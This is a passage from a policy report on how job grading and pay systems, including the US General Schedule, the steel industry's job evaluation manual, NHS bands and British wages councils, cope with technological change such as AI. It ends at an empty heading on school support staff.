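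Menchaca blames such descriptions for persistent grade inflation, meaning that grades rise faster than the difficulty of the work. His account of the incentive is convincing, but the scale of the problem is hard to establish. Even with honest descriptions, the average federal grade would rise if agencies hired analysts instead of typists. To separate grade inflation from changes in the mix of jobs, somebody would have to re-evaluate a sample of jobs based on what people actually do.

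AI will probably make this problem worse. Standard wording that describes a job as overseeing automated systems could raise the scores of many posts, and AI tools, including OPM's own USA Class, can now draft it in minutes.

### The argument for market pay tables

The Niskanen Center wants Congress to replace the single pay table with a separate table for each family of occupations. OPM would compare each table with pay in the outside labour market every year.

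| | General Schedule | Niskanen proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of job | More than 400 series | About 30 families |
| Levels | 15 grades | 6 career levels |
| Pay tables | One | One for each family |
| Pay areas | 58 | 4 |
| Raises within a level | Ten steps over 18 years | Perhaps 1–3% a year for satisfactory work, plus up to 6–8% for merit |

Menchaca argues that the current pay table underpays people with scarce technical skills and arguably overpays administrative staff whose work other employers have automated or outsourced. He also wants "equal pay for equal work" to apply only within a job family, where people compete for the same jobs. The history of American bookkeepers and inventory clerks supports his argument, which resembles Hayek's. With separate pay tables, federal pay for the two jobs could have diverged as market pay did, without anyone having to rule on how much either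 job had changed.

But an annual comparison with the market would carry over any undervaluation of women's work, which the Australian reviews set out to correct. Confining equal pay to a single job family would remove the usual way of challenging that undervaluation, which is to compare a mostly female occupation with a mostly male one. Market comparisons also depend on finding the same job elsewhere. If one employer's budget analysts build forecasts and another's check forecasts that AI has produced, their average salary is not a good guide to pay for either job.

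Menchaca suggests having 30 to 40 labour economists and pay specialists at OPM run the proposed system, and expects the change to take five to seven years. Annual updates would then reflect changes in market pay much sooner than the present system does. They would not reflect changes in an individual job, because someone would still have to decide which of the six levels it belongs to.

The best defence of the General Schedule comes from the same report. Employees know when their next raise is due and what they need for the next grade, and agencies can forecast their wage bills years ahead. A job is in grade 12 whoever holds it, so managers have less room to favour men or white employees than if they set pay person by person. People across government understand roughly what grade 12 means, which helps them move between agencies and lets Congress legislate for the whole workforce. Holden (2019),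 in *Proposal to Cancel Occupational Series*, gives a similar justification for the standards, which is that they let different agencies classify jobs in the same terms.

Menchaca argues for abolition, so his list of the system's benefits deserves some weight. Most of these benefits do not depend on up-to-date standards. A grade can give employees predictable raises and agencies a common vocabulary even if its description mentions carbon paper. This may help explain why the system has outlived so many attempts to reform it. Equal treatment does depend on current standards, because it requires people in the same grade to be doing comparable work, and an out-of-date standard cannot ensure that.

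### Pay bands at Homeland Security and Defense

Under President George W. Bush, the government tried to replace grades on a large scale. The Transportation Security Administration was first, with a system that linked pay to performance. The Department of Homeland Security followed with MaxHR, and the Department of Defense with the National Security Personnel System. Both departments wanted a few wide pay bands instead of grades, with raises based on managers' performance ratings. In a wide band, a job can change a good deal before anyone has to reclassify it.

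Both schemes failed for reasons that had little to do with whether bands suit changing work. Congress authorised them on party-line votes, and the departments introduced them through disputed regulations without properly consulting the unions. Many employees and members of Congress saw performance pay as a threat to equal pay for equal work. When control of Congress changed, opponents ended the schemes before they had matured.

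The experiments are therefore poor evidence about whether pay bands can cope with fast technical change, but better evidence about what a new scheme needs to survive. The American departments lacked the kind of agreement between employers and unions that had enabled the Australian metal industry to carry out broadbanding, and they changed job categories and who decided each person's raise at the same time. A government that wanted wider grades because of AI could change the categories without changing who decides raises.

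### Clerical, analytical and software jobs

OPM's list of job series shows what happened to federal typists, and AI may affect other clerical workers in the same way. Agencies stopped recruiting typists, and the series shrank while those who stayed kept their grades. In April OPM proposed merging 14 series, with about 1,500 employees in total, into one general clerical series. The largest, office automation, has 862 employees. The merger would save OPM from maintaining 14 descriptions of work that computers have already transformed. But it provides no guidance on what grade to give an assistant who used to type letters and now checks letters written by AI.

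Standards that change slowly do less damage in shrinking occupations, because fewer people depend on them each year. Budget and program analysts are a harder case, because agencies employ them throughout the government and AI can now do much of their work well, such as summarising documents and drafting reports. If two agencies use the same software differently, one may describe its analysts as supervising the AI and the other as preparing material for it. Each agency classifies its own posts, so the two could put similar analysts in different grades, or quite different analysts in the same one. OPM oversees how agencies apply its standards, but with a third fewer staff it would struggle to inspect many thousands of position descriptions.

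For software jobs, the main risk may soon be overpaying rather than underpaying. Agencies have spent years seeking higher pay for programmers because the General Schedule undervalued a scarce skill. If AI lets many more people write software, as Althoff and Reichardt's model of simplified tasks would suggest, the market premium could shrink. Special rates are easier to introduce than to withdraw, because employees resist losing them. OPM can lower or freeze a special rate at its annual review, but it has no comparable yearly opportunity to revise the grades. Freezing a special rate would let regular pay catch up without cutting anyone's pay, although at ordinary rates of increase, the software could change again before that happens.

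## Job evaluation schemes in American steel and British public services

The US Office of Personnel Management can rewrite a federal job standard at any time, but it does not have to do so when the work changes. Some other schemes have a rule for reopening a grade. American steel companies and their union agreed that a job would keep its grade until its content had changed by a fixed amount. In Britain's National Health Service, trained evaluators decide whether a change is significant enough to grade the job again. The choice of rule affects how much a job can change before its grade has to be reviewed.

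### How the steel industry got one manual

In the 1930s, supervisors in American steel mills commonly set pay rates without checking what other departments paid. Some workers were paid by the ton, others by the piece or the hour. Under U.S. Steel's first union contract, signed in 1937, about two-thirds of all grievances, slowdowns and strikes were over unequal rates, according to *The "Cooperative Wage Study" and Industrial Relations* (Bean, 1961), a thesis on the scheme that eventually replaced those rates. Correcting rates one at a time did not help, because each correction set off new complaints, as managers at the Canadian steelmaker Algoma found in 1950.

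U.S. Steel and the union set up a joint commission in 1942. The company wanted to pay for any increases by cutting other rates, and cared mainly about pay differences within each plant. The union refused all cuts and wanted equal pay for similar work throughout the industry. After the talks failed, 12 companies began designing their own scheme, the Cooperative Wage Study.

The dispute went to the National War Labor Board, which settled wage disputes during the Second World War. The Board wanted an orderly way to remove unjustified differences in pay, but it rejected the union's demand for uniform rates across the industry. In November 1944 it ordered 86 companies to negotiate a simplified set of job classes with the union in each plant. It did not insist on job evaluation, because the union's distrust of the technique made a thorough evaluation seem impractical.

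The companies already had a draft manual, however, and the union agreed to try it at a plant in Gary, Indiana, chosen for its wide variety of jobs. The agreed version took effect in early 1947, when the companies had recognised the union for less than ten years. Stieber (1959) called the scheme the mature product of a young bargaining relationship in *The steel industry wage structure*, a detailed study of the American scheme.

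The manual scored each production and maintenance job on 12 factors, worth up to 43 points in total.

| Group | Factors and maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Training and skill | Training before employment 1; training and experience on the job 4; mental skill 3.5; manual skill 2 | 24% |
| Responsibility | Materials 10; operations 6.5; tools and equipment 4; safety of others 2 | 52% |
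| Effort | Mental 2.5; physical 2.5 | 12% |
| Working conditions | Surroundings 3; hazards 2 | 12% |

The total, rounded to the nearest whole number, was the job class. Company and union then bargained over only two figures, the rate for Class 1 and the step between classes:

hourly pay = Class 1 rate + (class − 1) × step

The Class 1 rate was $1.855 an hour and each class above it added 5.8 cents, so a Class 11 job paid $2.435. At the Steel Company of Canada (Stelco), where the union won the scheme in 1952, the union and the company classified 2,700 jobs without sending any to arbitration.

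The heavy weight on responsibility suited an industry in which one operator's mistake could hold up a whole chain of processes. It also preserved the existing order of pay. Many production workers in steel had long earned more than craftsmen, but other evaluation schemes ranked them lower, so the designers derived their weights from the wages mills were already paying. The manual made the old ranking consistent, without testing whether it was right, and gave both sides a way to place new jobs in it.

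### The full-class rule

A job kept its class unless its content changed. If the change amounted to at least one full job class, the company's committee proposed a new class and the union's committee reviewed it. The companies' biggest gain from the scheme was that the contract barred any grievance about an unfair rate for jobs that were neither new nor changed. Complaints about individual rates almost disappeared, and most of those that remained came from workers who said their duties had changed.

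The rule prevented arguments over trivial changes, and the narrow classes limited the resulting error. A Class 11 worker whose job had grown by just under one class was underpaid by less than 5.8 cents an hour, or about 2 per cent of pay. But several small changes could add up. Suppose an operator's job scores 10.6 points, which rounds to Class 11. New controls add 0.4 of a point for responsibility, and a faster line and more expensive material add 0.4 each. The job now scores 11.8 and belongs in Class 12.

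If the committees compare the job after each change with the job just before it, they see a change of 0.4 three times and never reopen the class. They must act if they instead compare the job with the description on which they based its class, because the total change is then 1.2. The rule therefore depends on somebody keeping the original description and adding up every change since. At least one later American steel agreement made this easier by requiring managers to tell the union in writing whenever they recorded a change to a job's description.

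Rounding causes another difficulty. A job at 11.4 points needs only 0.2 more to reach Class 12, while a job at 10.6 can gain 0.8 and stay in Class 11. Two jobs in the same class can therefore have very different room to grow, and the committees have to agree whether a "full class" means a whole point or a move across the line. Changes can also cancel out. If a machine takes away one point of manual skill and adds one point of responsibility for materials,

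Bargaining partly determined the classes. One company in Hamilton, Ontario, told Bean that it proposed classes averaging one below what it thought the jobs deserved, and Stelco's union committee often asked for one class more than it expected to get. The usual bargaining margin was therefore as large as the change that the rule required. A job could gain enough new duties to rise a full class and still be no higher than a tough union negotiator might have placed it at the start.

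Mills kept changing their equipment, but by 1961 nobody in Canada had carried out a general revision of the job classes. Union and company committees met periodically to deal with changed jobs, and Bean expected rapid technical change to bring them more claims than they could handle. Individual cases could also take years. Workers at the tube maker Babcock & Wilcox filed a grievance in January 1974 seeking a higher evaluation for the draw bench operator job, and the dispute was still with an arbitrator in April 1976, according to an opinion by Chief Judge Reynolds.

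### When skill rises and then falls

James Bright of Harvard Business School studied automated plants in the 1950s and found that the demand for skill often rose and then fell as mechanisation advanced. In *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, a paper for a 1963 meeting of arbitrators, the labour arbitrator Unterberger gave two reasons to expect this.

The skill an automated job requires depends partly on timing. While engineers install a machine and remove its faults, the operator needs more skill than before, because a malfunction can quickly ruin a lot of material or the machine itself. Once the machine runs smoothly, the operator no longer uses the extra skill. The skill required also depends on how far automation goes. Workers who monitor a process and take control when something goes wrong usually need more skill than they did before. If the machine corrects itself or shuts itself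 down, they only have to call for help.

The effect on a job's grade depends on the weights. Bright described an electrical firm that counted skill three times as heavily as each of its other factors (demands on the worker, responsibility and job conditions). The invented example below compares the firm's weights with weights close to those in the steel manual, where responsibility counts for half and skill for a quarter. The first four columns of figures give the job's level on each factor as a percentage of the maximum. Both schemes have a maximum of 600 points.

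| Stage | Skill | Responsibility | Demands | Conditions | Score, skill-heavy scheme | Score, steel-like scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 300 | 270 |
| Operator monitors and intervenes | 80 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 380 | 360 |
| Machine corrects itself; operator is still accountable for output | 20 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 200 | 315 |
| Machine corrects itself; operator can only report faults | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 140 | 135 |

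Both schemes raise the grade when the operator starts to monitor the machine. When the machine becomes self-correcting, the skill-heavy scheme cuts the score to well below its starting point, while the steel-like scheme can leave it above that point. The higher score depends on treating the operator as responsible for a process she no longer controls. If she is not treated as responsible, the two schemes give almost the same low score. Weighting responsibility heavily therefore doesn't settle the grade, because evaluators can still disagree about how much responsibility she has.

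Unterberger had to judge such a case at a pulp mill. On his first visit, an operator was bleaching pulp beside the machines, in steam and fumes so bad that both men sometimes had to leave the room. Unterberger raised the score for working conditions, and the job moved up a grade. Some time later, the same operator was sitting in an air-conditioned control room, watching dials and keeping records for all six of the mill's machines instead of the two he had run before.

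The union wanted more points for responsibility, because he now watched over three times as much equipment. The company wanted to lower the job by one grade, because the physical demands and unpleasant conditions had gone. It also argued that a strict reading of the manual would cut his responsibility scores, since he could do little about a fault except slow or stop the process and report it. Unterberger thought that a lower grade would be technically correct under the manual but wrong. The new job depended mainly on staying attentive, and the manual had no factor for attentiveness. The parties dropped the case before he had to decide.

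He suggested that arbitrators who had to apply an old manual should at least explain in their decisions what it failed to measure, so that employers and unions could bargain over a better one. He thought even an arbitrator with more freedom should not quietly invent a new scheme.

Timing is a problem whichever weights a scheme uses. Unterberger warned against grading a job while engineers were still installing the equipment, because the extra skill would be temporary but the higher rate would probably be permanent. A company can also wait too long. In another of his cases, the company had not set a permanent rate two years after installing a machine, because its engineers were still making small improvements. He required it to set one, since the worker's job had been stable for some time.

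The same distinction would help with AI. Even if a supplier updates payroll software every month, a panel can ask whether the payroll officer's own duties have settled. It would still have to decide whether checking the software's results is a lasting part of her job or one that will shrink as the software makes fewer mistakes.

### Reopening a grade in the NHS

NHS staff have a right to a new evaluation if the requirements of their job have changed significantly. The scheme does not define "significantly" as a number of points, so it has no equivalent of the full-class rule.

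| | Steel manual | NHS scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What reopens a grade | A change in content of at least one job class | A significant change in the job's requirements |
| Who decides the new grade | Management's committee proposes, the union's committee reviews | A panel from both sides |
| What happens in a dispute | A referee from each side, then arbitration | A review of the panel's decision, or the local grievance procedure if the dispute is about the job description |
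| Routine check | Committee meetings about changed jobs | A review of every job description at least every three years |
| Pay step | About 3% at the bottom of the scale | About 10% from the start of Band 3 to the start of Band 4 |

The looser rule lets a small change count when it could move a job to another band. NHS Employers quotes the handbook's warning that jobs close to a band boundary may change band after only limited changes, as the Finance Officer at the top of Band 3 would. But the evaluators have to guess whether the band might change before anyone has scored the job. If they decide against a new evaluation, they must explain the decision to the jobholder, who can dispute it.

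NHS bands are also much wider than steel classes, so most changes to a job leave it in the same band and fewer grades need to be reviewed. But when a job ends up in the wrong band, the error in its pay is much larger.

Some employers have made it harder to reopen a grade than the handbook allows. In *JE Sub-Group (STAC)* (2026), a letter sent to Scottish health boards in February, the employer and union chairs of the Scottish Terms and Conditions Committee told boards to stop using preliminary panels to estimate a job's band or recommend a profile. They also reminded boards that jobholders do not have to submit a job description with every edit marked, and wrote that financial oversight is not in itself a good reason to delay or reject a genuine request. A job can therefore keep an outdated grade because its employer does not want to pay for the right one, even when the work has clearly changed.

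The job evaluation annex that took effect in April 2026 is meant to deal with weak local practice in a scheme that, according to the radiographers' union SoR (2026), covers more than a million staff. Each employer must name a senior officer responsible for job evaluation and report on it regularly to the board. Employers in England must also send NHS England a yearly return on how they run the scheme. A new digital system should follow by April 2027.

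The annex keeps the 12-week limit for panels, but national data on actual waiting times do not seem to be available. NHS Employers suggests that local committees of managers and unions look at backlogs and how often panels meet the limit. These local figures leave out the time before a request reaches a panel.

### Health visitors and nurses

Health visitors are nurses who support families with young children. In January 2023 the Nursing and Midwifery Council, which regulates the profession, changed its education standards so that anyone newly registering as a health visitor needs a master's-level qualification. The national profile for the job was in Band 6 and put knowledge at level 6, but a master's-level requirement means level 7, as the NHS Staff Council's *Job Evaluation Group statement on archiving the health visitor profiles* (2025) explains. That difference alone ruled out a match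 with the old profile.

Moving from level 6 to level 7 of knowledge adds 40 points in the scheme's scoring chart. Band 6 runs from 396 to 465 points, so this increase alone would move any Band 6 job that had scored 426 or more into Band 7. The Royal College of Nursing says the health visitor's new total is too high for Band 6.

National evaluators took two and a half years to act after the standards changed. NHS Employers (2025) records that the profiles moved to a new template in November 2023, ten months after the change, with the same wording and scores. The Band 6 health visitor and Band 7 team manager profiles were archived on 29 July 2025, leaving two Band 7 profiles for specialist roles. In *Archived job profiles for health visiting roles* (2025), NHS Employers asked employers to send in jobs they had already evaluated, presumably as evidence for new profiles. In October 2026 the Job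 Evaluation Group, which maintains the scheme, was still clarifying its advice, this time for all nursing jobs that require the same registration (NHS Employers, *Job Evaluation Group advice*, 2026).

Archiving a job profile does not automatically change anyone's band. In its *Specialist Community Public Health Nurses and Agenda for Change banding pay campaign*, Unite encourages all its members in these jobs to review their band, and it ran online sessions for them in October and November 2025. Health visitors who do not ask for a review, or whose union is less active, may wait longer to be regraded.

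This change was easy to notice because a regulator published it and it corresponded exactly to a level in the scheme. If AI changed how health visitors assess families, a regulator might not announce it. The score rose because the entry requirement had risen and the evaluators treated that requirement as the knowledge the job needs. They did not need evidence that visits had become more difficult. As with the Australian trade certificate, AI could make the work much easier without lowering the score, at least until the regulator revised its standards.

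Nurses' profiles have instead changed through a review. The Royal Colleges of Nursing and Midwifery requested it to bring the profiles for Band 4 and above into line with current practice, training and roles, according to NHS Employers' *National nursing and midwifery job profile review* (2024). The Job Evaluation Group consulted on Bands 7 to 9 between October 2024 and January 2025, and NHS Employers planned to publish the revised set in the first week of June 2025.

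A revised profile can affect a nurse's pay only after her employer has an accurate description of her job and a panel has matched it to a profile. The NHS Staff Council issued guidance on rewriting nursing job descriptions in July 2025, and employers in England now report every quarter on their progress. A national change therefore leads to thousands of local ones, and each employer needs enough trained panel members to handle its share.

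### The Scottish colleges

According to the *October 2021 Update* from NJNC Scotland's Colleges (2021), evaluators had by then scored 94 per cent of the support staff roles in Scotland's 22 colleges and finished the work at six. Employers and unions were already discussing pay and grading options. Five years later, the two sides had no evaluation scheme that both accepted, and consultants were preparing to review what had gone wrong.

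In August 2025 the project was seeking money to evaluate thousands of roles using up-to-date job descriptions (NNC Scotland's Colleges' *August 2025* (2025)). The Scottish Government and the body that funds colleges then refused to go further without an independent review, because of problems implementing the earlier evaluation.

Meanwhile the unions had objected to the scheme itself, because the results gave staff too little detail to prepare an appeal. NNC Scotland's Colleges' *April 2026 Update* (2026) reports that three unions would not agree to continue with this scheme, or any other, unless their members could see how evaluators had rated their jobs on each factor. In March the project board agreed to look for alternative providers. By June the search was on hold until the funding body chose a reviewer, and in October the funding body announced that it had commissioned the consultancy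 KPMG.

NHS staff can ask to see the evaluation report for their job, so a dispute of this kind is less likely there. Suppliers of commercial schemes may treat the scoring as confidential, and staff may reject a result they cannot check.

The long delay has made the evaluation harder. NJNC Scotland's Colleges' *Latest News* asks colleges to trace the history of each job from 2018, and the Scottish Government has promised to fund backdated pay. A college administrator's job may have changed several times since 2018. Evaluators had scored nearly all the roles by 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, so those scores cannot reflect any use of it. To work out back pay fairly, evaluators may have to score two or three versions of the same job, relying on old documents and staff memories for the earlier ones.

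Evaluators in a sector-wide project also score some jobs well before others. If scoring takes three years and AI changes clerical work within two, the first scores will need review before evaluators reach the last jobs. Publishing each college's results as soon as they are ready would shorten the wait, but it would create the kind of pay differences between colleges that the project was supposed to remove.

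### Why employers and unions keep these schemes

Steel companies resisted the manual at first, partly because it cost money. When a plant introduced it, many workers got a rise and no worker's pay could fall. The union put the average increase at Stelco at 13 cents an hour. Yet Bean (1962) visited seven companies in Hamilton for *Joint Union-Management Job Evaluation in the Canadian Steel Industry*, and all of them said they would not give up the scheme without a similar one to replace it. One of them, Dominion Foundries and Steel, used it despite having no union. An imperfect ranking that almost nobody challenged was more useful to managers than hundreds of separate arguments about pay.

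Equal pay law gives British employers a further reason to use job evaluation. Under the Equality Act 2010, a woman can claim the same pay as a man whose work is of equal value. If a sound job evaluation has already rated her job lower than his, a tribunal must normally accept that the two are not of equal value. An employer with no such evaluation has to argue about the worth of the two jobs, and may lose.

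The protection covers only employers who follow the procedure. The new NHS annex says that the courts have found the scheme sound, but warns that departing from any part of the handbook can create a risk of equal pay claims, which each employer bears itself. This helps explain why the NHS accepts signed job descriptions, two-sided panels and consistency checks that slow down every decision.

The law gives employers less reason to keep scores up to date. An old score becomes weaker evidence as the job changes, but this matters to the employer only if someone brings a claim and can point to a better-paid colleague of the opposite sex whose work is of equal value. A payroll officer whose job has grown might have such a claim, but if she has no such colleague, equal pay law does not help her, however outdated her grade.

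The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive extends the demand for a documented ranking of jobs to employers that have never had one. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put it into national law. It requires pay structures that let people compare the value of different jobs by objective criteria, including skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. Workers may ask for the average pay of men and women doing work of the same value. An employer that has to report its pay gap must review pay jointly with workers' representatives if it finds a difference of at least 5 per cent in any category of workers and neither justifies it nor corrects it within six months.

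A company that ranks its jobs for the first time to comply will be scoring many of them while AI is changing the work. It will have to decide which changes should lead it to score a job again. If it sets a threshold, as the steel industry did, it would need to keep the original descriptions and add up small changes. If it leaves the decision to its own evaluators, as the NHS does, staff will need a way to challenge a refusal to rescore their jobs.

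## What happened to pay and jobs under Britain's wages councils

Until 1986, Britain's wages councils set separate rates for different kinds of job. Parliament then limited each council to a single minimum rate, so the councils no longer had grades and didn't need a rule for reopening them. Economists have used data from both periods to estimate how the legal minimums affected pay and employment.

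### From trade boards to one rate

Winston Churchill, then the minister for trade, set up the first trade boards in 1909 to protect workers in the "sweated" trades, where pay was very low. They covered ready-made tailoring, paper box making, lace finishing and chain making. The boards became wages councils in 1945. The system peaked at about 60 industries in the early 1960s, according to *The Effects of Minimum Wages on Employment* (Dickens, Machin and Manning, 1994). By 1992 the 26 remaining councils set minimum pay for about 2.5 million people, mostly in hotels and catering, shops, clothing factories and hairdressing.

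Until 1975, a council sent its proposals to the minister, who issued the wages order. After that, councils considered objections and issued the orders themselves. Most councils set many rates, which varied by age, occupation and region. A council that distinguished five occupations, three age groups and two regions would have had to keep 30 rates up to date.

The Wages Act 1986 limited the councils to setting one rate, for workers aged 21 or over, so a cook's legal minimum became the same as a kitchen porter's. In 1993 the government abolished the councils, arguing among other things that their rates reduced employment. Agriculture kept its own wages boards, but other industries had no legal minimum until the national minimum wage began in 1999.

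Ministers had closed some councils much earlier, including those for jute and paper boxes in 1969, assuming that employers and unions could bargain for themselves. The Cambridge economists Christine Craig, Jill Rubery, Roger Tarling and Frank Wilkinson studied several of these industries and concluded that collective bargaining had mostly failed to replace the councils, especially in small firms. Where there was no bargaining, each employer decided alone how to rank its jobs.

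### How a legal minimum can add jobs

In a fully competitive labour market, firms hire fewer people when a legal minimum raises the cost of labour. Dickens and colleagues built a model in which some workers stay even when a rival pays slightly more, so each employer has some power over pay.

Suppose a hotel employs ten cleaners at £3.00 an hour and could attract an eleventh only by offering £3.20. It would then have to pay all of them £3.20, so hiring her would raise its hourly wage bill by £5.20, from £30.00 to £35.20. If her work brings in £4.50 an hour, the hotel leaves the post empty. Suppose a council then sets a minimum of £3.20. The hotel must pay the first ten that much anyway, so the eleventh costs only £3.20 and the hotel hires her. If the council chose £5.00 instead, the hotel would not hire her and might dismiss some of the others.

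A new minimum therefore adds jobs at firms that were paying slightly less than it and removes them at firms that were paying much less. The net effect depends on how many firms there are of each kind. Using plausible figures, Dickens and colleagues calculated that employment would be highest with a minimum of 66 per cent of average pay, but that this would add only 0.5 per cent to the number of jobs.

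The result depends heavily on the spread of pay. When Dickens and colleagues cut the spread to a third of its original size, the best minimum rose to 98 per cent of average pay and added 8.2 per cent to employment. A single rate suits a group of similar workers, but in a varied group it will be too low for some and too high for others. The researchers concluded that different groups might need different minimums, which is an economic argument for grades. They described the calculations as illustrative, and actual pay did not follow the statistical pattern assumed in the model.

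### What higher minimums did to pay

The main evidence comes from the New Earnings Survey, which sampled 1 per cent of employees every April. Dickens and colleagues used the years 1975 to 1990 and measured how demanding each council's minimum was by what they called its toughness:

toughness = minimum hourly rate ÷ average hourly pay in the industry

The toughness of a minimum wage, meaning its ratio to the average wage, averaged 0.89 for women in pubs and other licensed premises without rooms, so the typical worker there earned little more than the minimum. For men in clothing factories, it averaged 0.44 between 1982 and 1990. Across the council industries, toughness rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s, when the government was hostile to minimum wages.

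Dickens and colleagues found that the councils raised low pay, although by much less than the increase in the legal rate. Some commentators had doubted that the councils had any effect, because enforcement was weak. The study compared yearly changes in the minimum with yearly changes in pay at each point in the distribution, allowing for whatever affected all the industries in a given year. When a council raised its minimum by 10 per cent after inflation, pay rose by about 2.3 per cent for a worker a tenth of the way up the distribution and by 1.5 per cent for one three-tenths of the way up. The effect was close to zero at the median and above.

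Wages council minimums fell behind other pay in the 1980s. Machin and Manning (1994), in *The Effects of Minimum Wages on Wage Dispersion and Employment*, found that this decline contributed significantly to wider pay gaps in council industries and did not increase employment.

### What they did to employment

The government's claim about jobs needed a separate test. Dickens and colleagues followed 18 groups of workers in six industries, namely three kinds of catering, clothing manufacture, food shops and other shops. They treated men and women as separate groups. They also split the last three industries into two periods, because statisticians had revised the official list of industries in 1980 and the old and new definitions did not match. They then estimated this equation for yearly changes:

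change in log employment = *b* × (change in log toughness) + year effects + sector trends + sales growth + error

| Measure of employment | Other factors allowed for | Estimate of *b* | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey headcount | Year | 0.313 | 0.136 |
| Survey headcount | Year, sector, sales | 0.409 | 0.189 |
| Survey headcount, using only changes driven by the minimum | Year, sector, sales | 0.455 | 0.274 |
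| Survey total hours | Year, sector, sales | 0.338 | 0.193 |
| Official employment series | Year, sector, sales | 0.143 | 0.072 |
| Official series, using only changes driven by the minimum | Year, sector, sales | 0.152 | 0.121 |

The first estimate means that a 10 per cent rise in toughness went with about 3 per cent more employment. All the estimates are positive, though several are too imprecise to rule out no effect. Earlier American research had typically found that a 10 per cent higher minimum cut employment by 1 to 2 per cent, and most of the British estimates are inconsistent with a loss of that size. *Minimum Wages* (Machin and Manning, 1992) had found the positive link strongest in catering. *The Effects of Minimum Wages on Employment* (Dickens, Machin and Manning, 1999) extended the data to 1992 and again found no loss of jobs.

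The two sources of employment data often disagree. The survey missed many part-time workers because it covered only people who earned enough to pay National Insurance contributions. The official series included them but did not match the councils' boundaries exactly. In seven of the 18 groups, mostly in retail, the two measures tended to move in opposite directions. The positive result holds with both but is less than half as large in the official series.

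The timing of increases is harder to deal with. A council's members came from the industry, and they may have agreed to larger increases when business was good and firms were already hiring. Employment would then rise along with the minimum even if the minimum eliminated some jobs. Controlling for sales growth should remove part of this effect. Using only the pay changes driven by the minimum does not help, because the council may have set the minimum in response to business conditions.

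An earlier study by Roger Kaufman (1989) found that council minimums reduced employment. Dickens and colleagues replied that he had relied mostly on the 1970s, concentrated on small manufacturing industries and left out retail and catering, where most of the workers were. He also seems to have included the jute and paper box industries, even though their councils had closed before nearly all of his observations. These criticisms are serious, but Dickens and colleagues used only councils with enough workers in the survey, so they cannot rule out job losses in the small manufacturing trades that Kaufman studied.

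On balance, the evidence gives little support to the claim that the councils destroyed jobs, at least in shops and catering. It is less convincing as evidence that they created jobs, and it does not show that a legal minimum is harmless however high it is set. *The distributional and employment impacts of nationwide Minimum Wage changes* (2021) warns that Britain's main minimum wage is now much higher relative to average earnings than earlier minimums were, which limits what the older studies can predict.

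### A minimum is not a set of grades

These studies test whether a legal minimum protected low-paid workers' wages and whether it reduced employment. They provide very little evidence on whether the councils updated their job grades as the work changed. For each year before 1986, Dickens and colleagues used only the lowest adult rate in each industry, not the rates for other occupations.

The finding about the median is indirect evidence about the higher grades. If councils had raised all their rates together, and employers had been paying the higher grades only the legal minimum, better-paid workers should have gained too. They did not, so either most of them already earned more than their grade's minimum or councils raised the upper rates by different amounts. The data don't show which. If the first explanation is right, the way councils ranked occupations had little effect on what skilled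 workers earned.

The 1986 Act would be a better test. Researchers could compare cooks' pay with kitchen porters' pay before and after cooks lost their own legal rate. If the gap narrowed faster than it did in similar jobs outside the councils' control, the grade had been holding cooks' pay up. But employers might keep to the old pay gap out of custom, which could hide the effect for some years. Young workers lost their legal minimum in 1986, yet Dickens and colleagues found that the adult rate still strongly influenced what employers paid them.

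Even that comparison would show only whether a grade affected pay, not whether its description was accurate. Supermarkets began installing barcode scanners in the 1980s, so cashiers no longer had to key in every price. The survey recorded cashiers' pay and hours but not their tasks, so it cannot show whether any council noticed this change in their work.

The councils' record is most useful for judging the effects of AI at the bottom of a pay scale. A single minimum does not depend on a job description, so it does not go out of date when new software changes the work. The British evidence suggests that few jobs would disappear if a central body kept the lowest rate too high for a few years after AI made the work easier, provided that employers have some power over pay and the rate is not extreme. This evidence does not extend to a payroll officer several grades up, because the British studies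 measured only the lowest minimum, whereas Australian awards set one for every grade. A single minimum also does not protect her pay for the knowledge that distinguishes her job from a junior clerk's.

The model's result about the spread of pay also suggests that a single rate for a grade will suit fewer employers if they use AI in different ways, because payroll officers' work will then vary more within the grade.

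### A negotiating body for adult social care

The Employment Rights Act 2025 allows ministers to set up bodies that resemble wages councils. The first in England will cover adult social care, which employs about 1.5 million people in around 19,000 organisations. Employers and unions will have equal numbers of seats under an independent chair, according to the Royal College of Nursing. Baroness Christina McAnea will chair the body, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New Chair to lead landmark care worker pay talks* (2026). Talks will begin in April 2027, and the first agreement should take effect by April 2028.

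The Department of Health and Social Care's consultation *Fair pay agreement process in adult social care* (2025) proposed a yearly cycle, with about six months for talks and six for implementing the result. Ministers would set a spending limit at the start. They would then check the agreement and could send it back. Once they ratified it, its pay rates would override any lower rates in workers' contracts. The draft *Adult Social Care Negotiating Body for England Regulations 2026* (2026) would also let ministers act if the two sides cannot agree. Like the councils before 1975, the body will therefore need a minister's approval for its agreements.

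The body could set grades. The consultation's suggested priorities included pay scales, a single minimum for the sector and one-off payments, and the body could limit a round of talks to particular roles. The government did not propose to require a scale, and the budget may determine whether the body sets one. The government has set aside £500 million for the first agreement, about £330 for each worker, or 17p an hour for someone working full time. The total increase could be larger, because councils' spending covers only part of the sector. But most care workers earn the national minimum or slightly more, and with so little to spend, the body may have to choose between raising the lowest rate and paying experienced staff more than new ones. If it raises the lowest rate, the wages council evidence suggests that pay gaps between grades will narrow.

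The government is drawing up the job descriptions separately. Its Care Workforce Pathway is a national career structure for care staff, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *A fair deal for care workers* (2026) introduced a third part in July, which adds specialist and related roles. The negotiating body may discuss career progression and could attach pay to the Pathway's roles, but it does not write the descriptions. If AI took over much of a care worker's record-keeping, the department might have to revise the role before the body could reconsider the role's pay, so there could be delays at both stages.

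The consultation mentions AI only as an example of specialised training that workers might need, alongside dementia care. It does not propose making technological change a reason to reopen a pay rate. The yearly talks would still give employers and unions a regular chance to reopen rates, which federal employees in the United States do not have.

An agreement cannot reduce anyone's existing pay. If software made a role easier and the body lowered its rate, current staff would keep the old rate while new recruits could start on the lower one. That protects people from sudden losses, but two colleagues doing the same work could earn different amounts for years.

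Some workers may also fall under two systems. One consultation question was whether the body should cover social care staff who work for the NHS or local councils and already have nationally negotiated terms. If it does, they will receive whichever terms are better, so a separate negotiation could raise a nurse's pay while her NHS band stayed the same.

### School support staff

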